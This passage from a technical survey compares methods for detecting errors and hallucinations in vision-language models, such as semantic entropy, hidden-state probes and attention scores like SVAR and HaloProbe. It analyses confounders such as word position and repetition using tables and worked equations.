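| Self-consistency | Answers only | Several more answers, often ten |
| Semantic entropy | Answers, sometimes also probabilities | Several more answers, plus comparisons by a second model |
| Asking the model | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" | One short run |
| Hidden-state probe | Internal activations, and labelled answers for training | Almost none after training |

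Access to the model often determines which method people can use. People who use a closed model usually can't see its activations and may not get its probabilities either, in which case they can only use sampling. Sampling takes the most compute for models that reason at length, because every sample repeats the reasoning, although the samples can run in parallel.

### Bad photographs and bad questions

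A good uncertainty score should rise when a photograph is too blurry to answer from. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine VLMs, including the recent Gemma 4 12B and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test used VizWiz, a collection of photographs that blind people took and the questions they asked about them. Crowd workers had already marked why people's answers to each question disagreed. Wang and colleagues used these marks and a check by three experts to assemble 150 clean items, 150 with poor photographs, 150 with invalid or subjective questions, and 122 where the photograph didn't settle the question, mostly because the question could refer to several things in it.

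The AUROC in this test compares doubtful items with clean ones, not wrong answers with right ones.

| AUROC against clean items | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: photo / question / mismatch | Gemma 4 12B: photo / question / mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.85 / 0.89 / 0.80 | 0.77 / 0.84 / 0.81 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.84 / 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.75 / 0.79 / 0.76 |
| Asking the model | 0.27 / 0.26 / 0.43 | 0.29 / 0.26 / 0.33 |
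| BICR, a supervised probe | 0.90 / 0.89 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.87 / 0.80 |
| SVAR, from attention | 0.83 / 0.82 / 0.68 | 0.83 / 0.84 / 0.71 |

Mismatches were the hardest problem for semantic entropy to detect in eight of the nine models. The probe was the best method for poor photographs but was close to guessing on Qwen's mismatches. Asking the models how confident they were did worse than guessing, because they reported more confidence on the doubtful items. Gemma often replied that it couldn't tell, and rating such a reply as true would be reasonable, which may partly explain its result. This can't explain Qwen's result, because the prompt that asked for its confidence left out its answer. SVAR did about as well as the uncertainty scores on poor photographs and questions. Wang and colleagues ran BICR and SVAR separately with different settings, so small differences from the other rows mean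 little.

The number of words in the answer, a much cruder signal, beat some of these methods. For Gemma, it separated poor photographs from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.87, ten points better than semantic entropy. Gemma refused to answer for 71% of the poor photographs and 3% of the clean ones, and refusals have a typical length. With length held constant, the AUROC of the best sampling score fell to 0.67 for Gemma and 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For InternVL3.5-8B, which seldom refused, length was useless and the best sampling score still reached 0.85. An AUROC from this kind of test is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with the AUROC for answer length.

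The benchmark's evidence about errors comes from computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, where the correct answers are certain. Wang and colleagues added noise, blur or typing mistakes to the inputs and looked for answers that changed from right to wrong. The rise in a method's uncertainty score identified these cases with a median AUROC of only 0.60, while the score on the damaged input alone reached 0.69. A score can therefore be good at detecting damaged inputs but only moderately good at detecting the errors they cause.

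### Combining signals

Token probabilities and hidden states could contain different information about errors. *HARMONY* (Mushtaq, Fabian and colleagues, 2025) tests this by training a transformer with 113 million parameters to predict whether an answer is right. The transformer receives each answer token with its probability and its hidden state from one layer, along with the question and the question's hidden states. The paper tests it on four older open VLMs with VizWiz and with A-OKVQA, whose questions require common sense as well as the picture.

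| AUROC for wrong answers, LLaVA-7B | A-OKVQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, corrected for length | 0.746 | 0.719 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.784 | 0.640 |
| Classifier trained on token probabilities | 0.799 | 0.805 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.787 | 0.857 |
| HARMONY | 0.840 | 0.873 |

These figures do concern right and wrong answers, and trained methods do better on them. The advantage of hidden states is largest on VizWiz, where many photographs don't contain the answer. In selective prediction, HARMONY let LLaVA-7B answer 61% of the A-OKVQA questions at a 10% error rate, compared with 44% with the hidden-state probe. But a high AUROC doesn't guarantee useful coverage when a model makes many errors. On VizWiz, coverage was only 16% with HARMONY and 15% with the probe.

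Trained detectors need labelled data. With LLaVA-13B, HARMONY needed about 2,000 labelled answers to match the length-corrected probability, which needs none, and about 6,000 to overtake the other trained methods. A trained detector may also learn patterns specific to the benchmark, such as which kinds of question a model usually gets wrong. Mushtaq and colleagues' ablation is some evidence against this on A-OKVQA. With only the words of the question and answer, the AUROC was 0.59. Adding either token probabilities or hidden states raised it to about 0.80 or 0.81, and adding both raised it to 0.84.

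The results on PathVQA, a set of questions about medical images, are more suspicious. HARMONY reached 0.973, but the classifier trained on token probabilities reached 0.969, far above the 0.824 for the same probabilities without training. Such nearly perfect error detection is surprising when the model performs poorly on the images. A test with the words alone would show how much of the result comes from recognizing types of question.

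Zhang and Carlone (2026), in *FUSE*, combine signals with less training on labelled answers. FUSE makes two estimates of a single quantity, the uncertainty $u$. The first comes from the input. An encoder normally represents a picture or a question as one point in a space of meanings, and FUSE replaces each point with a probability distribution that is wider for ambiguous inputs. This gives an estimate $m_0$ with variance $\sigma_0^2$. The second comes from $n$ sampled answers. FUSE takes a hidden state from each and computes $V$, which grows with the volume that these states span and is low when the answers mean nearly the same thing. Zhang and Carlone show that, under their assumptions, $V$ equals $a + nu$ plus noise of variance $\tau^2$, where $a$ is a known constant. So $(V-a)/n$ also estimates $u$, with variance $\tau^2/n^2$. They average the two, giving more weight to the one with less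 variance:

$$m = \frac{\dfrac{1}{\sigma_0^2}\,m_0 + \dfrac{n^2}{\tau^2}\cdot\dfrac{V-a}{n}}{\dfrac{1}{\sigma_0^2} + \dfrac{n^2}{\tau^2}}$$

If the estimate from the input is 0.2 with a variance of 1 and the estimate from the answers is 0.8 with a variance of 0.5, the weights are 1 and 2 and the weighted average is 0.6.

With LLaVA-1.5-13B, FUSE had an AUROC of 0.88 on VQAv2, 0.76 on OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, and 0.80 on the harder AdVQA. Semantic entropy had 0.84, 0.71 and 0.76. UMPIRE, an earlier method that uses the spread of sampled answers and their probabilities, was one or two points behind FUSE, so FUSE's estimate from the input seems to add little.

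Zhang and Carlone use 500 labelled questions to set a cut-off for abstaining, choosing the highest one that keeps the error rate among answered questions at or below 20%. That limit will hold on later questions only if they are similar to the original 500. On OK-VQA, averaged over all possible cut-offs, 77% of the answers the system chose to give were correct, against 73% with semantic entropy. The gain is modest given that the method generates 50 answers to every question.

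### What reasoning does to confidence

The models in those two studies answer directly. Many newer VLMs write out a chain of thought first, and Welch and colleagues found that this makes the uncertainty estimates that take the least compute less reliable. They measured the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which describes how quickly the error rate falls as a system discards its least certain answers. PRR is 0 if the answers are discarded in random order and 1 if the order is perfect. The table shows how PRR changed when they prompted Qwen3-VL-8B to reason before answering.

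| PRR without → with reasoning | Probability of the answer | Asking the model | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.71 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.26 |
| OK-VQA | 0.53 → 0.24 | 0.47 → 0.44 | 0.44 → 0.48 |
| MMMU-Pro (expert questions) | 0.45 → 0.12 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.11 → 0.43 |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 0.43 → 0.22 | 0.47 → 0.56 | 0.35 → 0.68 |

Without reasoning, the plain probability predicted correctness better than self-consistency did on all four datasets, the opposite of what the VLM Reliability Probe found on POPE. With reasoning, the probability predicted correctness poorly on every dataset, even where accuracy improved. The effect was often stronger in a version of the model trained to reason. On MathVista, that version got 80% of the questions right, against 64% for the ordinary one, but its probabilities had a PRR of 0.01.

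Welch and colleagues explain this by what they call implicit answer conditioning. In one example, a model measuring an object reasons its way to "3 inches" when the correct answer is 2. Its reasoning makes "3" almost certain as the final answer, so the probability reflects that the answer follows from the reasoning, not that the reasoning is correct. They tested this on 3,900 OK-VQA answers by blanking out every mention of the answer in the reasoning and recomputing the probability of the same answer. The PRR rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 without any reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. This is strong evidence for the explanation on OK-VQA, but the test is harder to interpret on MathVista, where random blanking did a lot of damage.

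Self-consistency avoids the problem because the model reasons from scratch for each sample and can reach a different conclusion. Welch and colleagues recommend it for models that reason, although its PRR halved on pet breeds.

### Errors that sampling and confidence miss

No score based on agreement between samples can flag a mistake that the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the original. Semantic entropy is then zero, which is lower than for many correct answers. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites that study's results for text-only language models, where semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for other errors but 0.46 for self-consistent ones, slightly worse than chance.

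Reasoning may make such errors a larger share of the total. Althoubi took two sizes of Qwen3, a text-only model that can answer with or without reasoning, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, this collision rate is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The rate is 0.6 when five wrong answers split four to one, and 0 when all five differ. Reasoning raised the rate in all ten comparisons over five benchmarks, typically by about 0.13. In the smaller model, reasoning also reversed the relationship between the answer's probability and its correctness, so that higher probabilities went with errors.

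This is compatible with Welch and colleagues' result, because reasoning can make right answers more uniform as well as wrong ones, and agreement may then still separate the two. Althoubi also found that reasoning reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14%. Agreement can therefore predict correctness better on average while the remaining errors get harder to catch.

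Hidden-state probes may detect some of the errors that agreement among sampled answers misses. *The Confidence Manifold* compares probes with semantic entropy, which measures that agreement, on TruthfulQA, which asks text-only models about common misconceptions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, while probes had between 0.77 and 0.92.

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, report something similar for VLMs. Their benchmark has 1,404 pairs of questions about simulated physics videos, in which one question of each pair has a definite answer and the other doesn't. In some of the unanswerable cases, a wall hides the outcome or the video stops too early to predict it. In others, the video is intact but the question isn't answerable, because it asks about a ball that doesn't exist, for example. A model should answer one question and abstain on the other, and the score reflects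 both:

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} \times \max(0,\ \text{correct abstention rate} - \text{false abstention rate})$$

A model scores 0 if it always answers or always abstains. The best of 16 VLMs, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.29. It got 63% of the answerable questions right but abstained on only 49% of the unanswerable ones. An instruction to say "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of correct abstention from 30% to 83%, with no loss of accuracy.

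Pramono and colleagues then trained simple probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B to distinguish answerable from unanswerable cases. They trained each probe on one kind of case and tested it on another. The AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91 across 12 such transfers. The best probe was trained on videos with a wall and tested on unanswerable questions about intact videos, so it can't have worked by detecting walls. When the researchers limited the unanswerable cases to those the model had answered anyway, this probe still had an AUROC of 0.87. These figures are somewhat too high, because the researchers used the test labels to choose the best layer for each transfer.

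They also added the "unanswerable" direction to the model's hidden states while it answered ordinary questions. This raised abstention from 11% to 54% when the instructions allowed "I don't know", but only from 0% to 1% under the standard instructions. The information can therefore influence the answer, depending on the prompt. In two other open models, adding the direction had some effect under the standard instructions too.

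This is good evidence that a VLM can contain information about missing evidence without that information appearing in its answer. It is weaker evidence about other errors. For example, a model that misreads a legible street sign has all the evidence it needs, so there is no reason to expect a probe for missing evidence to flag the error.

### A risk score doesn't give a reason

Even a perfect probe would output only a number. A blind person who learns that an answer has an error risk of 0.73 still doesn't know whether to take another photograph, rephrase the question or ask someone else. A heatmap at least highlights part of the picture, whether or not it predicts errors.

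Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, offer a partial solution by training separate probes for different kinds of failure. They used about 7,000 questions that require recognizing something and then recalling a fact about it, such as where an insect in a photograph is native to. For each of four VLMs, they sorted the questions with a series of tests:

1. Ask whether the picture shows a pale tussock moth, for example, and then ask the same about three wrong names. The model recognizes the subject if it gets all four right.
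2. Degrade pictures that the model recognizes until it no longer does. This produces failures that come from the image, to compare with subjects the model never recognized.
3. If the model recognizes the subject, check its answer to the original question.
4. If that answer is wrong, name the subject in the question. If the model now succeeds, it had the fact but failed to recall it from the picture. Otherwise, it probably lacks the fact.

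The probes predict these outcomes from hidden states before the model starts its answer. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the four models. For random scores, this area roughly equals the share of positive cases rather than 0.5, so each row has its own baseline.

| What the probe predicts | Best probe | Probability of the answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognizes the subject | 0.867 | 0.772 | 0.745 |
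| Degraded picture or unknown subject | 0.970 | 0.332 | 0.314 |
| Right answer, once it recognizes the subject | 0.627 | 0.300 | 0.296 |
| Missing fact or failed recall | 0.535 | 0.479 | 0.498 |

The probe was clearly useful in the third row, which is the closest to ordinary failure prediction. The answer's probability was no better than chance, and the best of the other standard uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy, reached only 0.314. That would be expected if most of these errors are made with high confidence. The second row looks better than it is, because Vo and colleagues degraded the pictures themselves with blur, noise and compression, and a probe may just detect the damage. The last row is barely above chance, so the probes can't reliably distinguish a missing fact from a failure to recall one.

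Vo and colleagues also used the predictions to choose a remedy. Depending on the predicted failure, GPT-5 repaired the picture, identified the subject, rewrote the question or supplied relevant facts, and the original VLM then answered again. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points, for example from 10% to 47% for Gemma 3 on plants and animals. In most cases, the largest share of the gain came from questions where GPT-5 supplied facts, so the improvement depended a lot on GPT-5's knowledge as well as on the probes. A person can still use the predicted category to decide what to try next, although it doesn't identify which detail of the picture the model got wrong.

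## Whether the attention signal survives controls for word position and repetition

VLMs hallucinate more towards the end of a caption. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) divides 1,500 captions from LLaVA-1.5 into claims and counts the hallucinated objects in each. The share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated rose from 4% in the first claim to 7% in the second, 10% in the third and 18% from the fourth claim on.

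Attention to the image also falls as a caption gets longer. This is at least partly because attention weights always add up to one and must be shared with more and more earlier words. Word position is therefore a confounder. A score like SVAR, which adds up a word's attention to the image, could detect hallucinated objects just because they come late, even if the model attends to the image equally for real and hallucinated objects at the same point in the caption.

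### How an average can reverse the comparison

In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions for 5,000 COCO images. For each object word, they averaged the attention on the 20 most attended patches over all heads in layers 5 to 18, the layers SVAR uses. Over whole captions, correct objects had more attention than hallucinated ones, as Jiang and colleagues had found. But when they compared words at the same position, hallucinated objects had at least as much attention as correct ones at most positions.

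This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined. The numbers in this table are invented to show how it works.

| Invented example | Correct objects | Hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the caption | 80 words, attention 0.30 | 20 words, attention 0.32 |
| Late in the caption | 20 words, attention 0.10 | 80 words, attention 0.12 |
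| Average over all words | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Hallucinated objects have slightly more attention both early and late. But most of the correct objects come early, when attention is high for every word, so their average is $(80 \times 0.30 + 20 \times 0.10)/100 = 0.26$. The average for hallucinated objects is $(20 \times 0.32 + 80 \times 0.12)/100 = 0.16$. In general, if $A$ is attention, $t$ is position and $y$ says whether the object is correct, then

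$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid y] = \sum_t p(t \mid y)\,\mathbb{E}[A \mid y, t]$$

and the weights $p(t \mid y)$ differ between correct and hallucinated objects.

On the invented data, a detector that treats low attention as a warning would rank every pair of words from the same part of the caption in the wrong order, even though its overall AUROC of 0.64 would suggest a weak but useful signal.

Repetition is a second confounder. Word position had made correct objects appear to receive more attention over whole captions, but repetition has the opposite effect at any given position. A caption that correctly mentions a dog often mentions it again, while a hallucinated object usually appears only once, so more of the hallucinated words at each position are first mentions. First mentions draw more attention to the image than later ones, which raises the average for hallucinated words. When Zohrabi and colleagues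 compared only first mentions at the same position, most of the difference between correct and hallucinated objects disappeared.

### Counting words as a detector

Zohrabi and colleagues' measure covers only 20 patches, so it isn't quite SVAR. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested SVAR itself, along with PAS, which adds up a word's attention to the earlier text. They used 5,000 COCO images and counted only the first mention of each object. Their baseline detector treats later words as more likely to be hallucinated, without using the image or the model.

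| AUROC | Word position alone | SVAR | PAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.834 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.885 | 0.887 | 0.891 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.788 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.739 | 0.793 | 0.771 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.722 | 0.762 | 0.749 |

On LLaVA, a word's position in the caption outperforms SVAR and nearly matches PAS. Dividing that position by the caption's length raises the AUROC to 0.847, higher than either method, but this requires the finished caption.

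Two detectors can have similar AUROCs for different reasons, so Chen and colleagues also edited the captions. For objects mentioned in the fifth sentence or later, they deleted the preceding sentences and recomputed the scores. This moves the object earlier in the caption but also removes the content of those sentences. In a second version, they replaced the sentences with text unrelated to the image, which removes the content but hardly changes the object's position. Comparing the two versions on LLaVA-1.5-13B, they estimate that position accounts for 93% of the fall in SVAR's risk score and 98% of the fall in PAS.

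They then kept the original captions but gave the model a blank grey image. SVAR and PAS detected hallucinated objects almost as well as with the photograph, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that SVAR measures how much visual evidence supports a word. Finally, they asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, which moved hallucinations towards the beginning of the caption. On these captions, SVAR and PAS did little better than chance.

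Word position probably doesn't itself cause hallucinations. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) cropped images to about a third of their area. In another test, they added two sentences of description to the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made hallucinations appear earlier. They argue that a model starts to invent objects when it runs out of ones it can recognize, which normally happens late in a caption. They also found that hallucinations tended to recur when they changed the prompt. Across five prompts per image, about 30% of the hallucinated objects appeared in only one response.

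Controlling for position could remove some of SVAR's real signal if attention to the image falls precisely when the model runs out of things to describe. But attention also falls for correct objects, and the blank-image result suggests that little of SVAR's success on LLaVA depends on what is in the picture. Position is also trivial to compute without access to the model, so an attention score is only worth using if it adds information that position doesn't provide.

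### HaloProbe's correction

Zohrabi and colleagues' detector, HaloProbe, separates what the caption's layout suggests about a word from what the model's internal signals suggest. Let $c$ be the word's position and repetition, and $s$ the internal signals. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the object is correct are

$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid s, c)}{P(\text{hallucinated} \mid s, c)} = \frac{P(s \mid \text{correct}, c)}{P(s \mid \text{hallucinated}, c)} \times \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid c)}{P(\text{hallucinated} \mid c)}$$

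The last factor is the prior odds. A small network estimates the prior, $g = P(\text{correct} \mid c)$, from position and repetition alone, using captions as the model normally generates them.

A second network, $f$, estimates the other factor, which is the evidence from the internal signals. It trains on resampled data in which half of the words are correct at every combination of position and repetition. In that data, the prior odds are always 1, so position and repetition alone can't help $f$ classify a word, and $f/(1-f)$ estimates the evidence from the internal signals. Multiplying the two factors and converting the odds back to a probability gives

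$$P(\text{correct} \mid s, c) = \frac{f g}{f g + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

For example, suppose the internal signals slightly favour a word, with $f = 0.6$. If the word comes early and $g = 0.9$, the result is $0.54/(0.54 + 0.04) \approx 0.93$. If it comes late and $g = 0.4$, the result is 0.5.

Resampling also deals with class imbalance. About 85% of the objects are correct, and the share is even higher near the beginning of a caption, so a network trained on ordinary captions can score well while learning little from the internal signals.

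For LLaVA-1.5-7B, $f$ takes 4,102 numbers as input, of which 4,096 describe attention. These are the average and entropy of each of the 1,024 heads' attention on the 20 most attended patches, measured when the model produces the word and again one step later. The other six describe the model's confidence and the word's position and repetition.

HaloProbe's AUROC was 0.935 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.918 on Shikra and 0.936 on MiniGPT-4. The closest published comparison for LLaVA is 0.902, from Jiang and colleagues' network, but it comes from a different sample of 500 COCO images, so the three-point difference is approximate. HaloProbe's accuracy was 90%, but flagging nothing would give about 85%. The reported precision and recall imply that it flags about 60% of hallucinated objects and 4% of correct ones.

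### Two ablations that disagree

Zohrabi and colleagues also used HaloProbe to correct captions. They either had GPT-5 delete the flagged objects from a finished caption or used HaloProbe to choose among several candidate continuations as the model wrote. Deleting flagged objects from LLaVA's ordinary captions cut the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 51.6% to 17.6%, and F1 stayed at about 75.

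They then removed parts of HaloProbe to see which ones mattered. The middle column averages results from three ways of correcting captions, and the last column comes from a separate detection test.

| Version of HaloProbe | Captions with a hallucinated object | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 19.4% | 0.935 |
| Without position and repetition | 36.1% | 0.921 |
| Without head-level attention | 22.0% | 0.828 |
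| Position and repetition alone | not tested | 0.817 |

Judging by the corrected captions, position and repetition matter most and attention hardly matters. Judging by detection, it's the other way round.

The choice of cut-off may explain much of the disagreement. AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks the words, but correcting a caption requires a cut-off to decide which words to delete. Without position, HaloProbe gives every word roughly the same high prior probability of being correct, so it needs stronger evidence to flag a hallucinated object late in the caption. The whole caption counts as a failure if HaloProbe misses even one hallucinated object.

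The caption cleanup behind the 22.0% may also have deleted many real objects along with the false ones. In the detection test, accuracy without attention was 84.4%, slightly below the 84.6% for a version with no useful information. If that version simply called every object correct, the detector without attention must have flagged slightly more correct objects than hallucinated ones. F1 would show whether the detector flagged many real objects, but Zohrabi and colleagues don't report it for these versions.

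The detection results are therefore better evidence about whether attention adds information. A baseline using the confounders, position and repetition, has an AUROC of 0.817. Adding the model's confidence raises it to 0.828, and adding head-level attention raises it much further, to 0.935.

The 0.921 without position and repetition is less useful as a control, because attention changes steadily over a caption and a network with 4,096 attention values can probably infer a word's position from them. In a better test, Zohrabi and colleagues balanced the test data so that position no longer predicted whether an object was correct, and the AUROC of $f$ was 0.877. They balanced only for position, so repetition may still have helped a little, but most of the signal evidently survives.

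The attention signal is much weaker in the hardest cases. Zohrabi and colleagues selected hallucinated objects from early in the captions (positions 10 to 30) and correct objects from late in them (positions 110 to 130), so that guessing from position would give the wrong answer. HaloProbe's average accuracy on these two groups was 62%, compared with 53% for a network trained without the correction.

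### Does attention to earlier text mean an error?

Two studies of attention to a caption's earlier text seem to contradict each other. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues found that more attention to the earlier text is associated with hallucination, which they explain as the model continuing from its own words instead of using the image. *AdaIAT* finds that, in captions for 10,000 COCO images, attention to the earlier text is typically 1.5 to 2.5 times as high for real objects as for hallucinated ones. It attributes this to visual information that the model has already extracted and condensed into the earlier text. Both explanations are plausible, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

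The studies measure different things. PAS is a total from layer 0, while *AdaIAT* compares the average per token in layers 5 to 18. As a caption grows, the total can rise while the average per token falls. Position alone could then produce both results, as another invented example shows. Suppose that real and hallucinated objects behave identically:

- After 20 tokens, an object word places 0.20 of its attention on the earlier text, or 0.010 per token.
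- After 100 tokens, it places 0.30 on the earlier text, or 0.003 per token.

If 80% of real objects come after 20 tokens and 80% of hallucinated ones come after 100, the average total attention is 0.22 for real objects and 0.28 for hallucinated ones, so PAS is higher for hallucinations. The average attention per token is 0.0086 for real objects and 0.0044 for hallucinated ones. This ratio of nearly 2 is in the middle of the range in *AdaIAT*.

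There is direct evidence that word position is responsible for the PAS signal. Chen and colleagues' estimate of 98% and Hoang-Xuan and colleagues' own results both support this. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention to the image, the instruction or the opening marker in layer 0 worked about as well as PAS. Position alone also works about as well on similar captions.

Repetition doesn't explain PAS's performance. Chen and colleagues counted only first mentions, and PAS's AUROC for LLaVA was almost the same as in the original study (0.840 and 0.842). Repetition may matter more for *AdaIAT*, which pools all mentions. The second "dog" in a caption can attend to the first, and real objects are repeated more often than hallucinated ones, so repetition would raise real objects' attention to earlier text. Nobody seems to have compared total and average attention to earlier text for first mentions at the same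 position, which would show whether any of the ratio in *AdaIAT* remains after controlling for repetition and position.

*AdaIAT* also reports an experiment that counts against Hoang-Xuan and colleagues' explanation. When attention to the earlier text is low, the method increases it in layers 5 to 18. This cut the share of LLaVA's captions with a hallucinated object from 49.0% to 31.4% and slightly raised F1. A simpler version, which always increases this attention in layers 0 to 5, cut the share to 24.0% but lowered F1 from 77.9 to 75.3. If attending to earlier text caused hallucinations, both changes should have made them more common.

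### Which attention claims hold up

Jiang and colleagues' claim that models attend more to the image when naming real objects than hallucinated ones is true of averages over whole captions. For LLaVA-1.5, the difference mostly reflects where in the caption the objects are named, and there is no good evidence that total attention is useful once position is known. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on position, and adding SVAR and PAS didn't improve its performance on LLaVA-1.5-13B.

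SVAR does seem to add information beyond word position in newer models. On Qwen3-VL-8B, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.505, compared with 0.372 for position and 0.208 for random scores. It also clearly beat position on InternVL2-8B (0.481 against 0.370), and had a smaller lead on Gemma 4 E4B. Part of SVAR's score still comes from position in these models, so its lead over position measures its value better than its AUROC does.

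Head-level attention survives these controls much better than averaged attention, and Zohrabi and colleagues' results suggest why averaging loses the signal. Among first mentions in LLaVA, attention in the first ten layers fell quickly as the caption went on and hardly differed between correct and hallucinated objects. In the last ten layers, attention was sometimes higher for hallucinated objects. Hu and colleagues found a similar increase in the middle and deep layers just before hallucinated objects. Averaging over layers mixes heads whose attention is higher for hallucinated objects with heads whose attention is lower, whereas a network can learn a separate weight for each head.

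The shape of an attention map might also remain informative after controlling for position, but the Attention Dispersion Score that Nguyen and colleagues use doesn't measure shape alone. Its formula uses the attention on compact regions without dividing by the total attention on the image. The score therefore rises when total attention falls, as it does later in a caption, even if the map keeps the same shape. Rescaling each map to the same total before computing the score would fix this.

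Questions with "Yes" or "No" answers avoid the problem, because the answer is always the first word. Zohrabi and colleagues adapted HaloProbe to such questions and used it to decide whether to keep LLaVA-1.5's answers. Accuracy rose from 86.8% to 90.7% on POPE's COCO questions and from 67.4% to 81.2% on AMBER's questions about relations. Part of the second gain may come from correcting a bias towards "No" rather than from attention, because LLaVA had missed 45% of the cases where the right answer was "Yes", and this version of HaloProbe also learns how often each answer is wrong.

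## Whether explanation signals add anything to the model's own confidence

If a VLM attends less to the image exactly when it has low confidence (measured by the probability or entropy of its output), an attention score will have a good AUROC for predicting errors. But adding that score to a system that already uses the model's confidence would not improve its predictions.

There is a general reason to expect explanation signals to add little to the model's own confidence. Attention weights, gradients and output probabilities all come from the same network processing the same image, so computing an explanation adds no new evidence about the world. If the model used its evidence well, its output probability would already reflect that evidence.

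The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Let $x$ be the image and question, $c$ the confidence and $e$ the explanation signal. Both $c$ and $e$ are functions of $x$, so anyone who could make perfect use of $x$ would need neither:

$$P(\text{right} \mid x, c, e) = P(\text{right} \mid x)$$

By this reasoning, confidence is redundant too. But a monitoring program can't make perfect use of $x$. It has only $c$, so $e$ adds information if $P(\text{right} \mid c, e)$ differs from $P(\text{right} \mid c)$. The two can differ because $c$ compresses everything the model computed into one number. Suppose 200 answers all have a confidence of 0.9. Of the 100 with strong attention to the relevant object, 95 are right, and of the other 100, 75 are right. Attention separates these two groups even though their confidence is the same. If each group had 85 right answers, attention would be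 redundant for these answers, whatever its AUROC over a whole dataset.

Output probabilities omit some information that helps predict errors. Mushtaq and colleagues predicted errors better from hidden states and token probabilities together than from either alone. Their result doesn't show whether attention or attribution maps recover any of the missing information.

### Attention against entropy on the same answers

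Wen and colleagues compared CADMP, their detector based on attention drift, with simpler scores, including SVAR (the total attention to the image) and the entropy of the model's output. They ran the comparison on three VLMs, with the same training and test splits for every score. They used COCO captions, POPE and Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 labelled kinds of object. For each VOC image, they asked about one object that was present and three that were absent.

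| AUROC, SVAR / entropy | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL-2.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 0.809 / 0.726 | 0.742 / 0.654 | 0.825 / 0.624 |
| POPE | 0.702 / 0.811 | 0.701 / 0.808 | 0.625 / 0.832 |
| Pascal VOC | 0.859 / 0.858 | 0.670 / 0.909 | 0.722 / 0.899 |

SVAR outperforms entropy by 8 to 20 points on captions but trails it by 11 to 21 points on POPE. On VOC, the two tie for LLaVA, and entropy is far ahead for the other two models.

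One likely reason is that entropy means different things in the two tasks. When a model splits its probability evenly between "Yes" and "No", the split indicates uncertainty about the answer. But a true caption can continue in many ways. After "next to the man is a", the model may divide its probability between "dog", "bicycle" and "bench" because all three are in the photograph, so high entropy there doesn't indicate uncertainty about whether the photograph shows a dog.

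The other reason, which is less favourable to attention, is that a word's position in a caption can mislead, and this comparison doesn't control for it. Chen and colleagues found that position alone beat entropy in all six VLMs they tested, by 0.834 to 0.734 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and by 0.739 to 0.685 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The ten-point lead on LLaVA is larger than SVAR's lead over entropy in the table, so position alone might have worked just as well as SVAR. Position doesn't help entropy in this way. When Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object, its risk scores from entropy and the word's probability stayed the same or rose, unlike those from SVAR and PAS.

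A signal that does worse in such a comparison may still catch errors that the better one misses. Chen and colleagues looked for such errors by giving LLaVA-1.5-13B its finished captions with a blank grey image. If the model still predicted a hallucinated object, they counted the error as language-based. On these errors, SVAR, PAS and three scores based on hidden states all beat entropy and probability, by 0.12 to 0.24 in area under the precision-recall curve. This makes sense, because a word that the text alone makes likely will have a high probability whether or not the object is there. But word position also beat entropy and probability on these errors, so the advantage may not come from attention. On the remaining errors, entropy and probability did about as well as the internal scores.

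### Why two studies disagree about entropy

Mann and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.502 for entropy and 0.541 for the answer's probability in LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE. Wen and colleagues report 0.811 and 0.792 for the same model and benchmark. If the first pair is right, almost any signal with some relation to correctness would improve on confidence, but if the second is right, most attention scores are worse than the confidence the model already provides.

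The studies differ in several ways:

- **Questions.** Mann and colleagues used 1,000 adversarial questions, while Wen and colleagues used 9,000 from all three versions of POPE. Confidence probably has an easier job on the mixed set, where many questions about absent objects are easy and get confident, correct answers. That could explain a few points, but hardly thirty.
- **Labels.** Mann and colleagues mark each answer right or wrong. Wen and colleagues mark answers as hallucinated or not, which could mean all wrong answers or only a wrong "Yes".
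- **Definitions.** Wen and colleagues compute entropy over the whole vocabulary at a single token. Mann and colleagues give no formula for theirs. If it averages over a reply such as "Yes, there is a dog in the image", the later words would dilute the one that matters.

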